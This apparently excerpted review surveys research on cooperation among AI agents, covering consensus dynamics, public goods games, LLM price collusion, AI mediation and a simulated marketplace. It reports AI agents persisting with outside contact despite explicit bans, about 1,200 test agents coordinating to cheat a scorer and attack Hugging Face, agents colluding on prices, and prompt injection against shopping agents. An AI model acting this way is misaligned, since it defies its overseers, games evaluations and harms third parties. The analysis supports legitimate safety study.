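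The Claude town also showed persistence that its operators didn't want. Its agents decided that their economy required contact with people outside the simulation, although nobody had given them this task. They divided up the work, opened public channels and got replies from four people. They kept pursuing this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. When the researchers finally cut off the contact, the agents agreed on a vow of silence, and their messages to each other fell by about 81%, even though they had been instructed to keep working. If we treat the restrictions as disturbances, the group was highly resilient in pursuing its own aim. Whether that is desirable depends on the aim and on who has the right to change it.

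Each of the eight towns ran only once, and the researchers warn that the results show what can happen, not how often. There is also no undisturbed run of the same town for comparison, so the harm an attack caused can't be calculated. The towns used different models, but chance could also have affected their ranking.

Emergence AI has a commercial interest in the subject. The technology news site Verdict notes that the company builds autonomous agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses. Akkil and colleagues conclude from the first experiment that safety has to be judged for the whole system of agents, tools and surroundings, because a model can behave differently around different agents. This conclusion suits the company's business, but it also has some support in the results. In the later experiment, some agents that did dozens or even hundreds of harmful or unwanted things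 a day among copies of themselves almost stopped when they lived with other models. The company has released the prompts and logs of the first experiment, so others can check at least that part.

### How a stable group can preserve an error

The towns that acted on the false announcement had ten agents each, but larger groups can also agree on something without a good reason. In *Science Advances* in 2026, De Marzo and colleagues reported that groups of up to 1,000 LLM agents converged on arbitrary choices. Such agreement is useful when any option will do as long as everyone picks the same one, such as which side of the road to drive on. It becomes a problem when the group settles on a worse option.

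A simple model shows why. Suppose that 100 agents choose between A and B in repeated rounds. Each sees which option the majority chose in the previous round and picks it with a probability of 90%. If 55 agents start with B, about 90 will choose B in every later round. If a shock then switches 30 of those 90 to A, the other 60 are still a majority, so about 90 agents choose B again in the next round. The shock would have to switch at least 41 agents to make A the majority choice.

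By any measure that rewards a return to the earlier state, this group is extremely resilient, whether or not B is right. If B is a fishing quota that will empty the lake, the group protects it against the few members who have noticed the problem just as well as it would protect a sensible quota against a few greedy members.

Copying also removes the main advantage of a large group. If 101 agents each have a 60% chance of being right and decide independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, because their mistakes mostly cancel out. If 100 of them copy the first, the group is right 60% of the time, and adding more copiers doesn't change that. The second group may look more convincing because its agreement is unanimous. Agents that share a language model can have a similar problem without copying anyone, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

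The experiments in this section contain a few signs of this. In the first Claude town, 98% of votes were in favour of the proposal. Akkil and colleagues consider 55 to 85% healthy and treat anything higher as a sign that proposals pass with hardly any opposition. But a high rate could also mean that the proposals were good, or that agents had settled their differences before the vote. The debating teams of Huang and colleagues provide better evidence because their answers could be checked. Some of those teams did better after a planted error disturbed their discussion, which suggests that they had been agreeing too early.

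This evidence doesn't show that large groups of LLM agents would hold on to a belief they could easily disprove. Converging on an arbitrary option is reasonable when the options are equally good, but an agent that can see the majority is wrong has a reason to leave it. Researchers could test how strong that reason is by giving groups a question with a known answer and starting most of the agents on a wrong one. They could then vary how many agents start with the right answer, whether the others can check it themselves, and whether all the agents run on the same model.

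## Do AI agents make groups of people more cooperative?

Most of the groups described so far contained no people, so they can't show how people respond when some members of their group are machines. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models, with language models that stand in for people, and with experiments on people. Only the experiments measure how people actually react, but the models help explain why some kinds of agent might work better than others.

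### Agents that always contribute and agents that copy

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) simulated the public goods game in groups of five. Each member can contribute 1 point to a pot, and the game multiplies the pot by a factor r and splits it equally among the five. With r = 3, a contributor gets back 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 points from their own contribution and so loses 0.4. Contributing raises a member's own score only if r is above 5.

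This simulation represents people as 1,024 players, each defined only by a probability of contributing that starts at 0.5. Players that earn more leave more copies in the next generation, and a few of the probabilities change at random. Hintze and Adami replaced some of each player's four partners with AI agents, ran the population for 10,000 generations and compared three policies.

The first policy, which requires agents to always contribute, didn't change the players' own behaviour. If r is 3 and two of the partners are agents, their contributions bring every member 1.2 points. Members get those points whether or not they contribute themselves, so a member who contributes still loses 0.4 points by doing so.

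Under the second policy, each player controls how often the surrounding agents contribute. The players evolved to make the agents contribute while keeping their own points, since the agents' contributions didn't come out of the players' points. *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*, a news report in The Brighter Side of News, describes the policy as backfiring. That is too strong, because the players were no less cooperative than they were without agents.

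Under the third policy, agents copy the player. With two copying agents, a player who contributes adds 3 points to the pot instead of 1. The pot grows by 9 points, the player gets 1.8 of them back, and contributing now gains 0.8 points. In general, contributing pays when r is at least 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × the share of partners who copy):

| Share of partners who copy | Smallest r at which contributing pays |
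|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 100% | 1 |

The third policy works much as the contracts described earlier do, by changing what a selfish player earns by cooperating. It also depends on an unusual feature of the simulation, which is that each game counts for only one player and all the agents copy that player. Suppose instead that three people and two agents share one game, and each agent contributes the average of what the people contribute. Each point a person contributes then adds only two thirds of a point from the agents, and the person recovers that point only if r is at least 3, rather than 1.67. Hintze and Adami also assume that agents copy without error, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

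They measure cooperation, not welfare, which matters for the first policy. Its agents didn't make anyone more generous, but they left each player 1.2 points richer in the example. Whether that is an overall gain depends on who supplies the points the agents contribute, which the simulation leaves out.

### Why more agents can mean less cooperation

*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) models a network in which people play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. People occasionally copy a neighbour's strategy, slightly favouring neighbours who earn more. Bots hold some places in the network and never change their behaviour. Neutral bots give their neighbours no payoff. Reciprocating bots give cooperators the payoff of mutual cooperation and defectors the payoff of mutual defection.

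In the main simulation, the network has 800 places with four neighbours each, and cooperating costs 0.4 points and gives the neighbour 1.4. With these values, the paper's formula gives roughly the following long-run shares of cooperators among the people:

| Places held by bots | With neutral bots | With reciprocating bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 42% |
| 40% | 55% | 78% |
| 90% | 51% | 55% |

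Cooperation in the simulations peaked when bots held between 40 and 50% of the places. The formula becomes less accurate once bots hold more than half.

Up to a point, even neutral bots increase cooperation, because they separate some cooperators from the defectors who would exploit them. If there are too many bots, cooperators can no longer form clusters, and defectors have few cooperative neighbours to copy. Cooperation then drifts back towards 50%, the level to expect if payoffs had no influence. Hintze and Adami did not find this rise and fall, perhaps because strategies in their simulation spread regardless of location, so agents can't keep other players apart.

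Fu and colleagues also report cooperation rather than welfare, and neutral bots can raise cooperation while lowering welfare. Each act of cooperation adds 1 point to the total. Without bots, a person has four neighbours who each cooperate 42% of the time, so the average payoff is about 1.7 points. When neutral bots fill 40% of the places, a person has on average only 2.4 human neighbours, who each cooperate 55% of the time, so the average payoff drops to about 1.3 points.

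Neither paper involved human subjects, and neither main model includes a language model. Fu and colleagues also ran simulations with language-model agents and again found a minimum and an optimal number, but the neighbours were still simulated. They note that real people may not change their strategies the way the model assumes. Their formula also applies only when payoffs have very little effect on whom people copy.

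### Language models in place of people

Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested whether agents running on GPT-4o mini react to changes in a public goods game as people do. If so, policymakers could try out a rule on agents before imposing it on people. The table compares the agents with earlier experiments on people, with contributions as a share of what each player started with:

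| Change to the game | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Calling it the "Teamwork Game" instead of the "Taxation Game" | 60% instead of 40% | Above 60% instead of below 40% |
| Making contributions public | About 6% higher | About 60% instead of 35% |
| Giving players unequal amounts | The richest contribute less | The richest contribute 44% instead of 63% |

The agents' behavior changed in the right direction each time, but often by too much. The test of public contributions had only five games in each version. The agents may also have known the published results from their training data. Sreedhar and colleagues addressed this with a method that had been used in a different game but, as far as they knew, never in this one. They had agents read phrases such as "we are family" before playing. Contributions were again higher than after phrases about profit, at 65% compared with 30%. This makes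 it less likely that the agents were simply recalling published results, although the direction of the effect is easy to guess.

The agents did worse at reproducing how people change over time. Sreedhar and colleagues note that people's contributions decline over repeated rounds until they are close to zero, but the agents' average contribution only fell from about 53 to 50% in five-round games. Sreedhar and colleagues count it as a success that the effect of the game's name faded, as it does in experiments with people. Contributions fell from 75 to 55% among agents playing the "Teamwork Game" and rose from 30 to 45% among those playing the "Taxation Game".

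*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found the same weakness in a larger test, which ran 12 openly available models through five well-known experiments. In a ten-round public goods game, people start by contributing about half of their points and end at about 15%. Eight of the 11 models with enough data matched people in the first round, but none did in the last. Only one model's contributions declined, and it had started at 15%. Contributions from a simple program that contributes when others do fell from 48% to 7%, much closer to the human pattern.

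Agents can respond to a rule in the opposite direction from people. In the human experiment Bin Tareaf used for comparison, people contributed more when they could pay to punish each other. When agents had that option, their final contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models he could compare. A policymaker relying on those four models would have rejected a rule that had worked with people. The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger ones may do better. Gao and Raffo also compared agents with people and concluded that current open models are "not yet reliable substitutes" for human participants.

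A close match between agents' behavior and people's wouldn't show that agents benefit anyone, because an agent that imitated people perfectly would free-ride as often as they do. The benefit would have to come from better policies, so researchers would need to show that rules chosen with the help of simulations work better for people than rules chosen without them.

### Experiments on people and machines

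Simple programs can help people coordinate. In a 2017 experiment in *Nature*, which Fu and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their work, Shirado and Christakis added bots to networks of people working together on a problem in which each person had to end up with a different colour from their neighbours. The groups did better with bots that occasionally acted at random. Nobody gains by matching a neighbour's colour in this task, so the experiment doesn't show that bots can overcome selfishness.

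*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) studies a situation closer to a social dilemma. In a collective-risk dilemma, members of a group decide how much to pay towards a common target, and everyone risks a loss if the group misses it. Groups were more likely to reach the target when people chose an artificial agent to play for them, though they still sometimes failed. The paper's explanation is that people who plan in advance can't react emotionally to what others do during the game. This result seems to contradict Hintze and Adami's result for user-controlled agents, but their users contributed nothing themselves and paid nothing for their agents' contributions. Reaching the target is a reasonable measure of welfare because it protects the whole group. The agents predate today's language models.

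The most direct evidence about language models and welfare is negative. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), 2,905 people played five two-player games for money, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and a trust game. In each pair, ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of one player. The other player made two decisions, one to apply if that person decided and one to apply if ChatGPT did. The person received the payoff in both cases, so being less generous to ChatGPT meant being less generous to a person.

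People trusted and cooperated less when ChatGPT decided for their partner. The researchers' welfare index, which combines decisions from all five games, fell from 0.69 to 0.65 when ChatGPT took over at random. When the partner had chosen to delegate, the index was 0.63 for decisions towards ChatGPT and 0.71 for decisions towards a person. Expected payoffs were 6% lower, with losses ranging from 3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. The payoff calculation matches the decisions people made towards ChatGPT, so it measures how they reacted to ChatGPT, not how well ChatGPT played.

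Adapting ChatGPT to its user's preferences, based on seven questions about personality, didn't reduce the loss. But there was no significant loss when people didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, even though they expected others to delegate. Dvorak and colleagues see this as a drawback of transparency about AI, but the study's design may also explain the difference. Players who didn't know who was deciding gave only one answer, while players who knew had to give separate answers for a person and for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. Showing each player only one kind of partner, clearly labeled, would separate the effect of knowing from the effect of being asked to compare. People's attitudes to ChatGPT may also have changed since the study.

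A more recent experiment points to a smaller role for labels. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people played ten rounds of a public goods game with a bot that the researchers labelled as either a human or an AI. The bot was scripted to always contribute, to contribute if others did, or to free-ride. According to the paper's subtitle, group behaviour, "not partner labels", predicted cooperation. Labels may matter most in one-off decisions about a single partner, when people have no other information. The bot wasn't a language model, and the experiment measured people's cooperation rather than their welfare.

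Other recent studies are narrower. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma against a language model that the researchers introduced under three different identities. This can show whether people's choices depend on whom they think they are facing, but not whether they would have cooperated more without the model. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants only judged which decisions are appropriate when a person or a language model divides money on someone's behalf. In one test, they considered the same choice most appropriate in both cases.

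### A language model as mediator

Language models have had more success at helping people agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a system to write statements that a group of people with different opinions could endorse. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

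Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member first wrote an opinion in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statements. Members ranked these statements and criticised the one they ranked highest, and the system wrote a revised version.

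To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and had one member of each write statements for the other five. Those five preferred the system's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. This comparison measures approval, and the system's advantage is modest.

The researchers measured agreement separately, as the percentage of a group on the majority side of a question minus the percentage on the other side. A five-person group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60, so each member who switches to the majority adds 40. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, which is equivalent to about one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

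In a control experiment, another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. Their agreement didn't change, so seeing other views was not enough to bring people closer together. But the AI may not have been essential, because opinions converged similarly in discussions where the group preferred the human mediator's statement. The AI's clearer advantage is speed, because it wrote statements in seconds and people took several minutes.

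More agreement isn't necessarily better for the group. The initial majority grew more often (in 29 to 32% of discussions) than the minority did (20 to 26%), although the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group. The system doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

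The study also didn't measure welfare or cooperation in the sense used in the games. Participants gave up nothing when they endorsed a statement, and nobody had to act on it. Researchers could test whether the mediator improves either one by having groups discuss how much each member should pay into a common fund and then play a public goods game with real money. Some groups would have the AI mediator, some a human mediator and some none. If the groups with the AI contributed and earned more than the others, the mediator would have improved their welfare as well as their agreement.

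## Does cooperation among agents serve the people outside the group?

A rule or an adviser can benefit every member of a group while people outside it lose more than the members gain, as happens most clearly in price-fixing.

### Two sellers and ten customers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them $4 a unit, and each charges either $6 or $9. Ten customers each want one unit and buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly between the two if the prices are equal. Six would pay up to $10 and four up to $7. A customer who buys gains the difference between their limit and the price.

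| Prices | Seller A earns | Seller B earns | Customers gain | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $6 | $10 | $10 | $28 | $48 |
| A charges $6, B charges $9 | $20 | $0 | $28 | $48 |
| Both charge $9 | $15 | $15 | $6 | $36 |

For the sellers, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging $9 is the cooperative action. If both cooperate, they earn $10 more in total and the customers lose $22. Six customers pay $3 more each, and four stop buying, although the product is worth $3 more to each of them than it costs to make.

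The contracts described earlier would work here too. If anyone who charged $6 had to pay the other seller $11, charging $9 would become the dominant choice. Tewolde and colleagues' theorem also covers this game, because it only requires every player to prefer the new outcome, and the customers aren't players.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the main failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026). Agents miscoordinate when they share an aim but fail to achieve it, like two drivers who don't mind which side of the road they use but pick different ones. In a conflict, agents with partly different aims leave each other worse off, as when both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two sellers who both charge $9 are an example of collusion.

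Better cooperation skills should reduce miscoordination and conflict among agents, but they can also make collusion easier. Tewolde and colleagues present CoopEval as progress on conflict, but a high score on it does not show whether agents would collude. Tewolde warns against treating more cooperation as inherently safer. He and his colleagues are now studying whether rules can support useful cooperation without helping agents collude against third parties.

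### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether pricing agents would keep prices high without being told to. Two firms sold similar products for 300 periods, each using a GPT-4 agent to set its price. The agents saw both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, their own sales and profits, and their own notes from the previous period. The prompt told them to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or retaliation, or say that the competitor was a program. The agents could influence each other only through their prices.

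The researchers compared the results with the competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, and the monopoly price, which one owner of both firms would charge. With a cost of 1 per unit, the published demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.93. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price would raise the firms' joint profit by about 23 per period and cost their customers about 39, by the measure economists normally use with this kind of demand.

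Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should focus on profit, and the other invited risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually brings more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions. They were much higher with the profit version, sometimes above the monopoly price, and joint profits came close to the monopoly maximum.

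Agents given the profit version also said, when asked, that lower prices bring more sales, so knowledge doesn't explain the difference. But the two versions differ in several phrases, so the experiment doesn't show which phrases mattered. A shopkeeper could choose either version in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether such wording would lead a seller to collude, it said no.

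The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. To test this, the researchers reset finished runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence warning against price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the gap between the monopoly price and the cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. The notes therefore have a small effect on the price.

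Actual retaliation was also mild. With the profit version, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, the agent cut its next price by about 1 cent. A permanent cut of the same size would eventually have lowered the agent's price by about 2 cents. Under the published demand formula, an agent charging the monopoly price could still gain by undercutting a rival that responded so weakly. The expectation of a price war probably did more to keep prices high than the agents' actual retaliation.

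Fish and colleagues say that their findings also hold with GPT-5.2, with noisy demand and with firms using different pricing agents. Agents may collude more openly if they can talk to each other. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a report by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, about Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulated vending business. The agent proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Agents can also collude without agreeing on a price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where firms sold several products, the agents divided up the market.

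### When prices stay competitive

In other experiments, the effect shrank or disappeared under some conditions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents based on DeepSeek-R1 compete and changed one factor at a time. "Patient" agents were told to maximise profit over a long horizon, and "short-sighted" agents over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
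|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

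Differences in patience and information made it harder for the agents to keep prices up. An agent that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably notice a price cut, so its threat to punish one isn't credible. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Adding a competitor didn't always help customers, since prices were furthest above the competitive level with three sellers. A regulator therefore can't assume that a market with several different models will be competitive.

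Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested pricing programs in a market where high prices are harder to sustain. The products are identical and everyone buys from the cheaper seller, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. This happened with most of the standard learning programs, but language models that set a new price every period, after seeing a full record of past prices, kept prices high.

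Language models in another set-up moved towards the competitive price. They saw only summaries of the past and chose a set of prices, with a probability for each, to use over the next 25 periods. The same kind of model can therefore harm customers in one set-up and not in another, but the two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most. When the researchers mixed set-ups, one agent sometimes held its price high while the other kept undercutting it slightly, and both prices could stay above cost.

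High prices aren't unique to language models. UCB, one of the standard programs, kept prices near the ceiling when it played against a copy of itself. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but customers pay the higher price whether or not the behavior meets the legal definition.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI cooperated on a much larger scale and attacked a company that had no part in the test. OpenAI invited the research nonprofit METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

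OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills and intended each to work alone. Flaws in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the others were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

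The agents cooperated only with each other. They were trying to get the program that scored the test to pass them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Hugging Face suffered much of the harm, because the agents gained access to private data in its systems. They also broke into a computing environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and undermined OpenAI's own test.

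The agents gained very little in return, unlike colluding sellers, who make money from their customers' losses. By 13 July, the agents hadn't found a general way to fool the scoring program, and they had spent much of their effort trying to get past a check that OpenAI hadn't included.

### What the agents could do together

The agents organised themselves for days without a person directing them. One became a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all work assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents also agreed on ways to reserve shared resources and to veto each other's plans, but these didn't always work. One agent invited objections to a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. According to Wijk and colleagues, the group still achieved things that a single agent of similar ability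 probably couldn't have, even with much more time.

The agents had similar problems and shared an aim, so an agent that passed on a discovery lost little and could expect help in return. In a few cases, agents explicitly traded favours. Most of this cooperation therefore differed from cooperation in the social dilemmas, where a player gives something up by cooperating.

The experiments that Wijk and colleagues call "self-risking" come closer. Agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and several broke or ended their own runs. Other agents recruited for these experiments and pressured candidates that had little budget left. One recruiter argued that the candidate had already lost its chance of a good score, while its experiment could save hundreds of others. An agent that believed this would have been giving up very little. The agent that first proposed one type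 of self-risking experiment cancelled its own shortly before finishing, because it judged that the benefit didn't justify the risk to its task.

### Why some agents gave up their own chances

*AI agents are learning to work together* (i24NEWS, November 2026) reports Or Rubin's analysis of the self-risking experiments. Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers three possible explanations for the agents' behavior. Developers train models to be agreeable, so an agent may give in when others keep asking. Models have also learned from a great deal of human writing about solidarity and sacrifice. Some training also rewards agents for a shared result, which can make it worthwhile to sacrifice one agent. Rubin stresses that these are hypotheses and that nobody should assume the agents feel solidarity.

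The investigators' report gives some support to the first and third explanations. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. A researcher also said that the agents' training had included working with other agents in some cases. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective", then tried to delay, and finally agreed to an experiment that would make it fail. This looks more like giving in to pressure than concern for others.

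The agents' written reasoning also shows that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board still joined in quickly. They expected the attack to be useful to the group and tended to help agents they regarded as peers. According to the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, at least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious.

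This evidence about motives has serious weaknesses. The investigators couldn't read over a thousand very long records in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing, and warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They also couldn't rule out that it had lied. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine this.

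Researchers could test the explanations with the method Fish and colleagues used on their pricing agents. They would return an agent to the moment before it agreed to sacrifice its run and change only the messages it received. The agent would get a single neutral request in some trials, repeated pressure in others, and a request that helped nobody in the rest. If pressure mattered and the benefit to others didn't, agreeableness would be the better explanation. OpenAI shut down the internal research model after the incident, so outside researchers would have to start with GPT-5.6 Sol.

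### Rules that protect outsiders

The abilities the agents showed in July aren't harmful in themselves. Agents that divide up work and share discoveries could also repair software or manage a fishery, and suitable rules, such as the contracts described earlier, can make that worthwhile for them. But rules also have to prevent some cooperation. Competition law, for example, lets companies agree on a safety standard but not on prices. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* looks for ways to adapt such measures to AI agents.

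Keppo and colleagues suggest limiting how much data competitors share and encouraging them to use different kinds of algorithms. These measures could also hinder useful cooperation. Fishing agents need to see each other's catches to enforce a quota, just as sellers need to see each other's prices to keep them high. A limit on data sharing that helps in a market could therefore do harm in a fishery.

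To judge a rule, researchers have to measure its effects on outsiders. Keppo and colleagues argue for measuring outcomes, such as how far prices exceed the competitive level, because nobody can reliably establish a language model's intent. Researchers can calculate the competitive price in a simulation but would have to estimate it in a real market. Bichler and colleagues add that inspecting prompts and models isn't enough, because how a seller sets up its agent also affects prices.

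Tewolde proposes "mechanism cards", based on the documents in which AI companies describe their models. A card would state what a cooperation mechanism requires and guarantees, how well it performed and which safety failures testers saw. It would be more useful if it also reported outsiders' gains and losses separately from the players'. In the example of the two sellers, the card would show a $10 gain for the sellers and a $22 loss for the customers.

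CoopEval could produce such figures if its games included a bystander who makes no moves but receives a payoff. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each act of cooperation adds 1 point to the players' total. If each act also took 3 points from the bystander, mutual cooperation would give the players 2 more points in total than mutual defection, but the bystander would lose 6. Agents instructed to maximise their own points would have no reason to avoid that loss, so the rules would have to protect the bystander.

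One way to do this would be to let a contract take effect only if the bystander signs it too. If each act of cooperation took less than 1 point from the bystander, the players could compensate the bystander fully and still gain, so all three could agree. If it took more than 1 point, full compensation would exceed the players' gain, and a bystander that looked after its own payoff would refuse to sign.

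## How much do these results tell us about deployed agents?

Test games differ from real use in several ways, and the differences don't all bias the results in the same direction. For example, the bystander in the last example knows exactly what it could lose and can refuse to sign, whereas a deployed agent, meaning one in use with real users or money, can affect people who don't know it exists.

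### Which way the games mislead

Some of the simplifications probably make agents look more cooperative than they would be in use. Most of the groups described so far were copies of one model, whereas deployed agents will increasingly meet unfamiliar agents from other developers that serve other users. In CoopEval, players did much worse when partners changed every round than when the same players kept meeting.

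Automatic enforcement has a similar effect, because it spares agents the disputes over broken contracts that companies would face. The games also contain few adversaries. Some studies added a greedy newcomer or a faulty team member, but these followed a fixed script. Someone who can make money by deceiving a deployed agent has a reason to look for its weaknesses.

The instruction to maximise points works the other way, because it can greatly reduce cooperation, as the section on one-off games showed. Most users want more from an agent than the highest score, and may also want it to keep promises or stay on good terms with the other side. CoopEval's baseline of almost no cooperation is therefore probably too pessimistic for agents with ordinary instructions, but it may be about right for pricing agents, whose owners tell them to maximise profit.

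Because the games use known payoffs, their results could overstate or understate how well deployed agents would cooperate. A game's prompt states what every outcome is worth to everyone, so an agent can calculate how large a penalty for defection has to be. An agent that shops for someone has to infer what they want from a short conversation and can only guess what the seller wants. This uncertainty makes good contracts harder to write, but it also makes it harder for the agent to see that it would gain by defecting, and a model that can't calculate that gain may fall back on ordinary norms of fairness.

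The length of a run can also bias the results in either direction. Short runs miss slow failures, such as a shrinking resource or a growing store of bad memories, so they make groups look more stable than they are. But when agents know which round is the last, they can appear less cooperative than they would be in an open-ended relationship.

Standard testing does little to fill the gap. Developers and customers often compare models on public leaderboards, which show almost nothing about how a model treats other agents. These leaderboards collect results from many benchmarks, or standardised tests. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues looked through popular leaderboards such as Artificial Analysis, LLM Stats and Vellum, and identified only two benchmarks on multi-agent systems among hundreds. One was Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business, and they describe the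 other as "knowledge benchmarks on finance". Their count doesn't cover research papers, where multi-agent tests are common.

### A simulated market

Simulated markets are a step closer to real use, because agents have to find each other, talk and pay. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Microsoft, in which each customer and each business has an agent acting for it. The customers and businesses are all invented. The customers want to order Mexican food or hire a contractor, and the larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

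Each customer asks for one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. The researchers set the value of a satisfied request at twice the average price of its items. A purchase that lacks any item or extra is worth nothing, but the customer still pays:

customer's gain = value (0 if anything is missing) − price

Suppose the items cost $15 on average, so the value is $30. A customer who pays $14 at a restaurant with live music is $16 better off, while one who pays $12 at a restaurant without it is $12 worse off. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases.

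For comparison, Bansal and colleagues calculated what simple rules would achieve. Two of the rules choose among businesses that sell the right items, without information about which offer the extras; one picks at random and the other picks the cheapest. A third picks at random among the businesses that meet every requirement, without information about prices. The upper limit is the result of always choosing the cheapest business that meets every requirement.

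When agents had to write their own search queries, several leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, beat both rules that ignore the extras, but not the rule that takes them into account. When the program gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the upper limit. Agents can evidently learn useful details by asking, such as whether a restaurant has live music.

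But none of the rules represents a person with a phone and a web browser, so the experiment can't show whether customers gain from having an agent. The welfare measure also leaves out the businesses, so it counts each dollar an agent saves its customer as a gain, even though the restaurant loses that dollar. If the measure included the restaurant's revenue but ignored its costs, the $14 purchase would be worth $30 in total, and changing the price wouldn't change that total.

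Consumer welfare fell when agents saw 100 search results instead of three, by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses wasn't associated with better results.

One reason may be that agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model, first offers won 60 to 100% of the time, and third offers rarely won. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first, although by their own figures it was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors (60% against 13.3%). They warn that businesses would compete on speed instead of price or quality. How much customers lose depends on how much the offers differ. If the businesses are identical, as they were in a related test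 of search rankings, the customer loses nothing by taking the first offer.

One experiment included dishonest businesses, and models differed in ways that would have shown little if every business had been honest. Some businesses put false awards, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors into their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, planting text that looks like an instruction to the agent reading it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attacks. GPT-4o and two small open models didn't, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

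The simulation is harsher than a real market in one respect, because nobody in it learns from one purchase to the next and a dishonest restaurant never loses its customers. The simulation also has no built-in social dilemma. Customers do badly because their agents make mistakes, not because the agents pursue goals of their own. The results are therefore better evidence of how competently agents serve their users than of whether agents cooperate.

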